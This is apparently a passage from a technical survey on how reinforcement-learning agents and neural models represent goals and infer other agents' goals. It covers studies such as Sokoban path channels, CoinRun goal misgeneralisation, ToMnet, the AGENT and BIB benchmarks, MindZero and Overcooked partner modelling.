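A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced much of the mechanism in the weights. It found channels that each stand for a direction and are active on the squares where a box or the agent will move that way. Some weights start short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets, and others extend each piece one square at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which can travel back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.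 Erasing the stored contents of 37 of the path channels cut the proportion of levels solved by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels that didn't represent paths cut it by 10.5%.

The 2025 paper concludes that learned optimisers exist and that this network is one. The 2024 paper had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense, because the researchers found no sign that it holds several plans at once and chooses the one with the highest value. The later work found competing pieces of path, and the strength of their activity acts somewhat like a value. The network selects among alternatives rather than just following a list of habits, but whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser depends on how explicit the objective has to be.

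The network's objective is harder to find. The training reward penalises long routes, but the network's activity along a path does not represent the path's length. The network tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. The aim of getting boxes onto targets appears to be built into the weights that start paths at targets. In the 2024 study, edits based on a probe for the next target changed behaviour as intended in only 4.6% of cases. So the network can revise its plans, but there is no evidence that it stores their goal in a form it could examine or replace.

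### Subgoals in Craftax

Sokoban has only one goal, so it is poorly suited to studying goals that can change. *Searching for Goals* describes a study of Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for many achievements. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent that kept track of its current subgoal could use the same navigation and combat skills for each subgoal.

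The study trained a network of about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps, then trained probes on its activity to predict likely subgoals, such as the next item the agent would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network represents its subgoals. If the agent has wood and is standing beside a crafting table, an onlooker can guess what it will do next. A probe can make the same guess because the network's activity contains information about the observation, even if the network represents no subgoal. In Sokoban, by contrast, the agent's future moves were hard to predict from the raw board.

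A tie with the baseline doesn't show that subgoals are absent either. If the observation almost determines what the agent will do next, an agent with an explicit subgoal would produce the same tie. In the same study, steering the agent by adding the probes' patterns to the network's activity did not make it pursue other goals. That is better evidence against a stored subgoal, though the probes may have found the wrong patterns. In Sokoban, edits based on a probe for the agent's own movements worked in at most 20.7% of cases, while edits to the movement channels that Taufeeque and colleagues later identified worked in 53.2%.

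Changing the weights was more successful. The study retrained copies of the agent, each for another 50 million steps on a new reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches. It then transferred only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. Transfers for two tasks could mostly be combined so that the agent pursued both.

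Each set of transferred weights came from training on one particular reward, and the study found no common place where one could insert an arbitrary goal. The transfer is therefore only weak evidence that the agent keeps its goals in a small, replaceable part of the network. The study interprets the transferred weights as strengthening reflexes, such as those useful for gathering coal, and concludes that the agent has no long-range reasoning that one could aim at a new goal. That seems a fair reading, although the evidence comes from one agent and a few simple methods.

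### Which goal training produces

Even if a network represents a goal, that goal might not be the one its designers intended. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

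A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When tested for misgeneralisation, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that cycled through moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made misgeneralisation much rarer. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level fetched them anywhere.

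The original agent may not have had a single goal. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but when the experimenters let the agent pass through it, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall. As the researchers point out, none of this shows that the agent was a learned optimiser, because an agent can misgeneralise without doing any internal search.

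*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few levels in which the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that can stop that close to the best possible score can produce this agent. In the paper's gridworlds, when the substitute for reaching cheese was reaching a corner, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two. About 1% was enough when the substitute was a dish.

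To fix this, they train the agent on the levels where its score falls furthest below the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those levels. This worked at 1% in the corner world, and the researchers proved that an ideal version would always work within the range of levels it covers. The practical versions sometimes failed, particularly in a game with keys and chests, where the best achievable score was hard to estimate. The method also requires a designer who can generate levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and who can reward the right goal in those levels.

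Agents can have consistent preferences between goals even when training doesn't determine which they should prefer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most of them then learned to reach a second kind. They tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which the agents had never had to choose between in training. A single score for each object, similar to a chess rating, was enough to predict which object in a pair the agent would reach more often. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs that weren't used to fit the scores.

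These preferences depended on the agent's earlier training. Features of the first target stayed attractive after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the second target's other feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas most of the agents trained on yellow lines had relied on colour. Which feature matters more may therefore depend on the images and network used. Brown and Young's study is limited by its use of only one random seed for each training sequence, since the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes.

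*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. Researchers can often discover which goal an agent has learned by moving the coin, or predict it from the agent's training history, as Brown and Young did with some success. Nothing in the training required the agent itself to discover its goal. In every ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward, and noticing the ambiguity would not increase either agent's reward.

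Placing some coins at random makes running right less rewarding, so the learning algorithm produces a different habit or goal, but the agent still gains nothing by checking what it is pursuing. Checking would help if the agent could act on what it found, for example by asking which goal its designer had in mind before committing to one.

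## Learning to infer another agent's goal by watching it

An observer that has to predict another agent does better if it infers that agent's goal, whereas an agent in CoinRun gains nothing by checking its own goal. Researchers can specify how goals lead to actions and have a program reason backwards from the actions, or they can train a neural network on many agents and let it learn whatever helps to predict them. Most recent methods combine the two approaches.

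### Inverse planning in a corridor

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning goes from the actions back to the goals that would explain them, as the observer did on the red-and-blue board. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions, and P(actions | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take those actions. The observer multiplies the two for each goal, then scales the results so that they add to 1.

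The earlier observer assumed that an agent steps towards its target four times in five. A more general assumption is that better actions are more likely, with the probability of an action a in situation s proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward that an agent with a given goal can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues sensibly. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always chooses the best one.

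Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a possible goal at each end, and a step towards its goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it. With β = 1, the agent steps towards its goal with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. An observer that starts from even odds and sees one step left should therefore give the left goal a probability of 0.88. After a second step left, the probability is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98. If the second step goes right instead, the odds are even again.

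The observer's conclusion depends on its starting odds and on the value of β. An observer that initially gave the left goal a 5% probability would raise it to 28% after one step left and 74% after two. If β were 0.1, a single step would move an observer from 50% to only 55%, because an agent with so low a β often goes the wrong way.

The planner makes this method flexible. In the earlier example with the S-shaped wall, the route to the red object on the left began with steps to the right. A planner given the wall's position finds this route, so the observer counts a step to the right as evidence that the red object is the goal, without any new training. But someone has to supply the list of possible goals, the rules of the world, and a planner fast enough to run for every goal.

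### A network that learns to predict agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues tried to replace all of this with learning. Their network, ToMnet, predicts what an agent will do next in 11-by-11 gridworlds with random walls and four coloured objects. Its input is a few past episodes of that agent and usually the beginning of a new one. This input includes the whole board and every move, but not the agent's rewards or policy.

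ToMnet has three parts. A character network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and sums the lists into a description of the agent, which stays fixed during a new episode. A mental-state network combines this description with the agent's moves so far in the new episode to describe its current mental state. A prediction network uses both descriptions and the current board to output probabilities for the agent's next move, the objects it will pick up and the squares it will visit.

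The training loss is high when ToMnet gives a low probability to what the agent actually did. For the next move, it is

L = −log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

where a is the agent's actual move, x is the board, the two e's are the descriptions, and π̂ is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.5 for the actual move costs 0.69, and a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11. Similar terms for the objects and squares have equal weight in the total.

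ToMnet was trained by supervised learning, with the correct answers taken from recordings of the agents' behaviour. It observed the whole gridworld but never acted in it or received a reward. It was also not given the agents' goals, so representing those goals was useful only because it helped predict behaviour.

The simplest agents had no goals, just fixed probabilities for moving in each direction or staying put. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single move. If an agent from that population has moved up once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will do so again. In the most variable population, the chance is only 25%. A ToMnet trained on a single population came close to the ideal predictions for that population, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it. It predicted agents from other populations less well.

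Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that planned optimal routes and strongly preferred one object. A fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for each step that they generally went for the nearest object. ToMnet could often tell the two types apart from one past episode. If an agent had taken a long route to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere on a new board. If the agent had gone to the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearby. An observer that remembered only which object the agent took last time would have predicted that object again in both cases.

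The hardest agents to predict had learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw the 5 × 5 squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was tested on another 120. Each group contained only 30 separate networks, because the researchers made each network into four agents by relabelling the objects. The test networks came from the same training procedure as the first group, with new random seeds.

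On the test agents, the prediction network alone had an average loss of 1.12 for the next move, and the full ToMnet had 0.73. These losses mean that the actual move typically got a probability of about 33% without the two descriptions and 48% with them, compared with 20% for guessing among the five moves. For the objects the agent would pick up, the loss fell from 0.36 to 0.14. Adding only the character network reduced it to 0.16, which makes sense because an agent's favourite object never changes.

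The prediction network relied on the character description. When the researchers gave it a different agent's description, the loss for objects rose to 0.78, much worse than with no description. In another experiment, they limited how much information the description could hold. The descriptions then separated the agents by type and by favourite object, and also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by keeping a wall on its left, and the other by keeping a wall on its right.

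### False beliefs on a grid

An observer also has to allow for the other agent's mistaken beliefs, as in the earlier example of objects swapped without the partner seeing. Psychologists often study this with the Sally-Anne test, in which a child says where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a false-belief test for ToMnet. The agents had to reach a star before going to their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly change places. An agent with a 5 × 5 view could notice changes only within two squares, so if its favourite object was further away, it still headed for the old location. ToMnet saw every change, so when the agent missed one, ToMnet had to predict that it would act as if nothing had moved.

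After training on 40 agents with memory, ToMnet correctly predicted that 40 other agents would be much less likely to return to the old location after a swap they could see, and that a swap out of view would make little difference. It did not learn a sharp boundary at two squares, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents. When the population included agents with different fields of view, ToMnet's predictions also varied with what each agent could see, which it had to infer from the agent's past behaviour.

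The predictions showed the same pattern even when training included no swaps, so ToMnet could not have memorised how agents respond to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn that agents act on their own picture of the world just by watching competent agents with limited sight. Part of the result might have a simpler explanation. If ToMnet had learned that nearby objects affect an agent's next move more than distant ones, the predicted effect of a swap would also fade gradually with distance. That rule would still have to vary with the agent's field of view.

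In these tests, ToMnet predicted the agents' behaviour but did not state their beliefs. To get statements about beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. This worked in the gridworld, but it depends on true information about mental states, which Cuzzolin points out is lacking in realistic settings.

### Tests borrowed from infant research

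ToMnet's main tests used boards from the same generator as its training boards, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of situation. Two benchmarks from 2021 were designed to measure this, using a method from research on infants. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. In the benchmarks, a model watches an agent and then rates how surprising its next behaviour is. The model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the unexpected behaviour as more surprising than the expected one, so guessing gives 50%.

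Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 short 3D animations in which a simple shape moves past walls, gaps and ramps to reach objects. The tests cover four kinds of reasoning:

- Preferences: an agent that chose one object over another should choose it again when the objects change sides.
- Efficiency: an agent that jumped over a wall to reach an object should go straight there once the wall is gone.
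- Hidden obstacles: if an agent jumps behind a screen, there was probably something to jump over.
- Costs and rewards: if an agent will cross a wider gap for one object than for another, it probably prefers that object.

Shu and colleagues compared a version of ToMnet with an inverse planner. The planner uses a physics engine to simulate the path an agent would take under different combinations of preferences and movement costs, and gives more weight to the combinations whose simulated paths resemble those in the videos. In the main comparison, both models received the exact positions and sizes of everything in the scene.

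| Training | Learned network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| All types of test | 90% | 96% |
| One type within each kind of reasoning left out | 65% | 94% |
| One whole kind of reasoning left out | 71% | 94% |

Individual people scored 91%. The network scored almost as high when it had trained on every type of test, but it partly relied on a shortcut. In some preference tests, the less attractive object was behind a more difficult obstacle, so a model could be right just by predicting that the agent would avoid the obstacle. The network got all of these right, but when both objects were equally hard to reach, it scored only 57% on one type of test and 67% on another.

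The network did worst on a test it had not trained on, in which the surprising agent went straight through a solid wall. It scored 5%, so it almost always rated this as less surprising than the ordinary route. The planner scored 100% because its physics engine rules out walking through walls.

The planner did better largely because its designers gave it a physics engine, a method for planning routes and the assumption that agents pursue objects. It used the training videos only to estimate quantities such as friction and the effort of moving. As Shu and colleagues note, an accurate model of the scene and its physics may not be available in the real world. The network had to learn about both movement and preferences from 1,920 training trials, while the original ToMnet had trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples for its harder tasks. The comparison shows that knowledge of planning and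 physics helps a great deal when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that a network could never learn the same things from more data.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, uses flat shapes in a gridworld and keeps the test situations out of training. Its 28,000 training episodes teach the skills needed for the tests separately. In some, an agent crosses the board to reach the only object. In others, an agent consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. One test combines these, with an agent that must cross the board to reach the object it prefers.

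Three networks that summarised an agent's earlier behaviour, much as ToMnet does, learned the training tasks but scored only 26%, 48% and 48% on this test. Two tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third had learned which place the agent usually went to rather than which object it chose. In a classic experiment, infants of five and nine months focused on the object instead. After seeing a hand repeatedly reach for the same toy, they looked longer when it reached for a different toy in the old place than for the old toy in a new place.

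Other scores on this benchmark overstate the networks' ability to reason about goals. All three networks scored above 92% on tests of whether they predicted that an agent would take an efficient route to its object. But two of them were close to chance, at 50% and 57%, when they had to adjust their predictions for an agent that had previously taken pointless detours. In another test, an agent needs a key only if a barrier blocks its way. The networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but between 47% and 63% when they had to distinguish a necessary trip to the key from an unnecessary one. A network that always predicted the agent would go straight to the object would produce this pattern.

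These 2021 scores come from fairly small networks trained only on the benchmarks' own episodes. The scores are good evidence that learning the parts of a task in simple worlds doesn't guarantee that a network can combine them, but we can infer little from them about what networks with more data or a better design can do.

### Separate places for beliefs and desires

A designer can also build in part of the structure of inverse planning and let a network learn the rest. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to get food. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the destinations and may wrongly believe that some are closed. From a pedestrian's earlier walks, a network estimates how much the pedestrian likes each destination and whether they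 think it is open. The final part of the network predicts where the pedestrian is going now, using only these estimates and the current walk so far.

The designers therefore fixed the set of beliefs and desires a pedestrian could have, and let earlier walks affect the prediction only through them. The network learned to infer these from the walks, but the simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as training labels.

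After training on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, the network picked the right destination halfway through a walk 36.3% of the time for those pedestrians and 36.1% of the time for new ones. Random guessing among the 24 destinations would be right about 4% of the time. An inverse planner that gave more weight to destinations near the pedestrian's route was right 34.8% of the time for the familiar pedestrians and 40.4% for the new ones. Once the whole walk was visible, the planner was right 93.1% of the time for the familiar pedestrians, compared with 55.6% for the network. The planner had a built-in assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which makes the destination of a complete walk obvious.

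The structure seemed to help the network handle combinations of false beliefs not seen in training. Halfway through these walks, it scored 34.4%, compared with 28.5% for a network that had the same labels but could use other information from the earlier walks. For new pedestrians with new combinations of beliefs, the scores were 38.0% and 28.8%. All of these tests used the same 24 destinations, so they show transfer to new combinations of beliefs but do not test transfer to a new map.

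Most of the network's accuracy seems to have come from its estimates of pedestrians' desires. It was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian thought were closed, with an F1 score of 33%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. Removing its estimates of beliefs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The belief estimates are still useful for predicting what would happen if a pedestrian's beliefs changed. Changing a destination from open to closed in the network's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs reliably lowered the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go there.

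### Hypotheses from language models

A fixed list of beliefs and desires is practical for 24 destinations, but not for everything a person might want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to list possible beliefs and desires and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. The researchers did not train anything.

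In the main example, a person can eat at a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant, but can't see whether the Japanese one is open without walking most of the way there. The person walks towards the Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. With 20 hypotheses to choose from, GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 1.2% when asked directly, while the combined method gave it 48.4%. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined method gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

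On a larger set of these puzzles, the combined method using GPT-4o produced probabilities that correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer. Having code do the final calculation made no real difference for GPT-4o, but it helped some of the smaller models considerably. On questions about people looking for things in a household, the method raised GPT-4's score from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for people. When the person in the question had a false belief, though, the score rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%.

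This method transfers easily from restaurants to households because pretraining already taught the language model something about how people behave in both. This transfer makes the method useful in practice, but it is not evidence that a simple environment can teach goal inference.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose programs instead of goals. Its system, ROTE, generates short Python programs that could have produced the observed moves, then weights each program using Bayes' rule. It assumes that the right program predicts each move with probability 1 − ε, with the remaining ε divided equally among the other moves. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible moves, the predicted move has a probability of 0.9 and each other move has a probability of 0.02. A program that gets one move wrong therefore loses weight by a factor of 45 relative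 to one that gets it right.

The researchers tested ROTE in a gridworld with coloured blocks, using ten hand-written behaviours such as patrolling the grid. They also asked people to act out the same behaviours. ROTE predicted people's moves about as accurately as other people did, and more accurately than a neural network trained to imitate the agents or an inverse planner that used a language model. People were much better than ROTE at predicting some behaviours, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

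After watching an agent for 20 steps in one gridworld layout, ROTE could also predict the agent's next ten moves in a new layout without revising its programs or their weights. It was less accurate than in the original layout but more accurate than the other methods. The gridworld agents followed short scripts, which suits a system that writes short programs, but ROTE also did best in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents.

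ROTE predicts actions with programs that need not mention a goal. "Patrol clockwise" describes an agent's behavior but not its goal, while "go to the nearest green block" comes close to stating one. This difference should affect transfer, because a program such as "take four steps left" fails once the block moves.

### A planner that supplies the reward

Inverse planning with language models can be slow, because the system has to generate and evaluate many hypotheses each time it makes an inference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, used the planner during training instead. Their gridworld has eight objects, and a simulated human wants to put two of them next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. A language model that can process images sees the board and the human's path so far, then proposes some goals and gives each a probability q. For each proposed goal, a planner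 calculates how likely the human's moves would have been. The model's reward is

R = Σ qᵢ [ log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum rewards the model for giving high probability to goals that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second part is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

The corridor shows why both parts are needed. After one step left, an observer that assigns 88% to the left goal and 12% to the right goal gets a reward of −0.69. Being certain of the left goal gives −0.82, and staying at 50% for each gives −1.13. The reward is highest for the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Without the second part, certainty would get the highest reward. Nayebi identified a related problem, that bets rewarding only the best guess can leave an agent without graded beliefs, and this reward avoids it. It also doesn't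 require anyone to know the human's true goal.

In the gridworld, training raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 37.7% to 95.0% on 300 new questions with two possible answers. Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger general model, scored 83.7% without this training. The small model's original score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to read the images or follow the instructions.

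Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the inferred goals were useful to a helper. When the helper used a 4-billion-parameter model's predictions, the simulated human finished 1.4% faster before the model was trained and 23.0% faster afterward. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup, because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept changing direction. The comparison was not quite even, since only the trained model's instructions included the rule that the human always picks up the nearer object first.

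In a simulated household, the researchers replaced the planner with a large language model that judged how likely the actions were and whether a goal was plausible. The plausibility judgment discouraged explanations such as a person wanting to put an apple in the dishwasher. For one small model, training raised the speedup from 2.3% to 19.1%. Without the part of the reward that encourages several hypotheses, the speedup fell to 5.2%. In a separate trial, twelve people did household tasks in the simulator with help from the trained model and finished 19.7% faster on average. Because the model had learned from simulated people, this is evidence that its training transfers to real people, although the tasks and the simulator were the same.

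MindZero shows that a model can learn to infer goals from behaviour without goal labels, at least if it starts as a pretrained language model and researchers supply a good way to score its explanations. In the gridworld, the scoring method contained much of the knowledge that inverse planning normally requires, and the simulated human was itself a planner that usually took the shortest route. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for the gridworld and the household, so they did not test whether learning to infer goals in one helps in the other. The training also did not reward the models for acting on the goals they inferred. In both environments, a separate planner supplied by the researchers turned the predicted goals into the helper's moves.

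## Models of partners that form from task reward alone

ToMnet and MindZero learned to infer goals because researchers scored them on predicting or explaining behaviour. By contrast, an agent that works alongside others earns reward only for the task, such as delivering soup, but it may earn more if it tracks its co-players, the other agents in its environment. Several research groups have trained agents this way and then searched the agents' networks for a model of their co-players.

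### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used a game in which three agents on a plane have to cover three landmarks. The agents share a reward, which rises as the agent nearest each landmark gets closer to it and falls with each collision. They do best if each one heads for a landmark that the others will leave free. At every step, an agent receives 14 numbers that describe its position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. It has no memory. During training, a critic network receives the observations and actions of all three agents, but the network that chooses an agent's moves gets only that agent's 14 numbers.

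After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which landmark each co-player would end up covering. Given activations from the first of the network's two hidden layers, the probe was right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate when given the raw observation, so the network had computed something about the co-players' destinations that a linear probe could not read from their positions.

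The probe may be detecting something quite simple. An extended version of the study, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55 to 80% accuracy and notes that the probe beat chance even at the first step, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. A linear probe can't calculate distances from coordinates, but a hidden layer can, so a network that computed only which agents were close to which landmarks might produce the same result. Even a layer with random weights might make distances easier to read, so probing an untrained network would be a useful control. The extended version also notes that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which co-player is going where.

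The researchers then replaced two of the agents with scripted ones that each always went to its own landmark, so the remaining agent only had to go to the free one. In one training run, the three original agents had covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. With scripted partners, the rate was 65 to 78% when the free landmark was the one the trained agent had covered most often, and 2 to 5% when it was one the agent had almost never covered. The agents had divided up the landmarks during training, and one of them went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes.

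It is tempting to conclude that these agents represented their co-players' goals but could not use the information. However, the informative probe results come from agents that had trained differently. When agents have strong favourites, a probe can score well by always giving the same answer, so the researchers probed agents whose order they had shuffled in every training episode. Shuffling stopped an agent from learning, for example, that the second co-player on its list always goes to the third landmark. The extended version gives these success rates, averaged over five training runs:

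| Training | With co-trained partners | With scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several networks for each position | 60.8% | 29.5% |

The shuffled agents did almost as well with scripted partners as with each other. Training several networks for each position also added variety, but those networks still developed favourite landmarks and did no better with scripted partners than the standard agents did. Varied partners seem to help only if the variation makes fixed habits fail.

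### Food that another agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) uses a gridworld based on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee took more food when a dominant one could not see all of it. Only the subordinate agent learns. It gets 1,000 points for eating food the dominant agent can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant agent can see, and loses 0.1 for every step.

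The best agent ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where it was safe and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it wasn't. The first figure is more informative, because an agent that never ate would avoid unsafe food 100% of the time and lose only 10 points in a 100-step episode. The researchers trained four types of agent, and a linear probe could reliably decode from three of them whether the dominant agent saw the food.

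The four types of agent differed in whether they saw and moved relative to their own bodies or to a fixed map. The best agent did both relative to its body. An agent that saw relative to its body but moved by compass direction ate only 32.59% of the safe food. However, the map-based view was better when the researchers used labelled examples to train networks only to classify whether the dominant agent could see the food. Networks given that view passed 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given the body-based view reached about 83% after 20. An agent may therefore do badly because it can't use information about another agent to choose its moves, even when that information is easy to learn.

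The reward in this study depended on what the dominant agent could see, so the study doesn't show that agents start tracking others without a direct incentive. The task also had no obstacles, and the dominant agent could see any food in the half of the board it faced, so a rule about positions and directions was enough. Labash and colleagues say their agents probably did not reconstruct the other agent's view. They call the skill "level 0" perspective taking, since the agents needed extensive training on a task that children and chimpanzees can solve without training.

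### Soup with an unfamiliar partner

More recently, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with a reward that depends only on the task. The agents play Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game, in kitchens of at most five by five squares. Two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver. Early in training, the agent also got small rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot, but these faded out. The cooks' work has two parts, preparing ingredients and serving, and each partner has its own speed at each. The agent can't observe these speeds directly, but an extra action lets it choose which part its partner works on.

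A simplified example shows why the speeds matter. Suppose each soup takes 10 actions to prepare and 10 to serve, and the cooks work at the same time, so the slower one determines the rate. The agent acts every 3 steps. Its partner acts every 2 steps when preparing ingredients but only every 10 when serving. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, they finish a soup every 30 steps, or about 13 in a 400-step episode. If they swap roles, they finish one every 100 steps, or 4 per episode. If partners with the opposite strengths are equally common, an agent that always divides the work the same way averages between 8 and 9 soups.

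The incentive would disappear if the agent were much faster. An agent that acted on every step could do both parts alone in 20 steps per soup, as fast as it could with this partner's best help. Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that faster agents in the real game learned to ignore their partners' abilities. Slower agents struggled to learn the task at all, so the researchers chose a speed in between.

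The agent had a recurrent network with a memory, or hidden state, of 128 numbers. It had no component for modelling others, and its training did not reward it for predicting them. In training, the partner waited 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, with a separate wait for each part of the work. In testing, it waited 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps.

Across the five kitchens, this agent made more soup than one without memory and one that had trained with a single partner. Its partners also spent more of their time on the work they were faster at. The "unseen" test partners were not entirely new, since waits of 2 and 3 also occurred in training. The researchers kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results show what such training can produce but not how reliably it does so.

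The researchers looked for a model of the partner by recording the agent's hidden states with 46 different partners and training linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each part of the work. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent more time with the partner. The researchers tested the probes on new episodes with the same 46 partners, so the results do not show that the probes could predict the speed of a partner they had not been trained on.

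In another experiment, the partner changed halfway through a 600-step episode from one that was faster at preparing ingredients to one that was faster at serving. The agent had trained with such changes, though at unpredictable times and in only half of its episodes. After the change, it moved its partner mostly to serving, and soup production recovered. Its hidden states also shifted towards those from episodes in which the partner had been faster at serving from the start. Reversing the division of labour was always the right response in this test, so the agent did not need a precise estimate of the new partner's speeds. The partners also didn't adapt to the agent, whereas a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma might.

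Other changes could be much harder to handle. While a partner is serving, the agent learns nothing about how fast the partner prepares ingredients, so it can't tell a partner that is fast at both tasks from one that is fast only at serving. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove that this kind of gap can matter by constructing a game in which one of two models of a partner better fits the behaviour observed so far, but leads to worse decisions after the partner's behaviour changes.

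### Memory, variety and influence

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their agent with three others, each without one of the ingredients they thought important.

| What the agent lacked | Soup and division of labour | Partner's speed in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Less soup, worse division of labour | No hidden state to carry forward |
| Varied training partners | Less soup, worse division of labour | Readable, but less accurately |
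| Control over the partner's work | Not part of this comparison | Least readable |

The agent without memory saw only the current state of the kitchen, which reveals little about how fast a partner works. Its poor results fit Yamin and colleagues' theorem that an agent needs different memories when the same visible situation calls for different actions. But memory may also help with other parts of the game, so the gap in soup production does not measure how much modelling the partner helps.

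The agent that trained with a single partner had no incentive to distinguish between partners, yet the probes could still predict the speeds of new partners from its hidden state. A likely reason is that a slow server leaves finished soup in the pot for longer, and a recurrent network keeps some trace of its past inputs even if it never uses that trace. The evidence that training produced a model of the partner is therefore the probes' higher accuracy on the agent that trained with varied partners, not their success alone.

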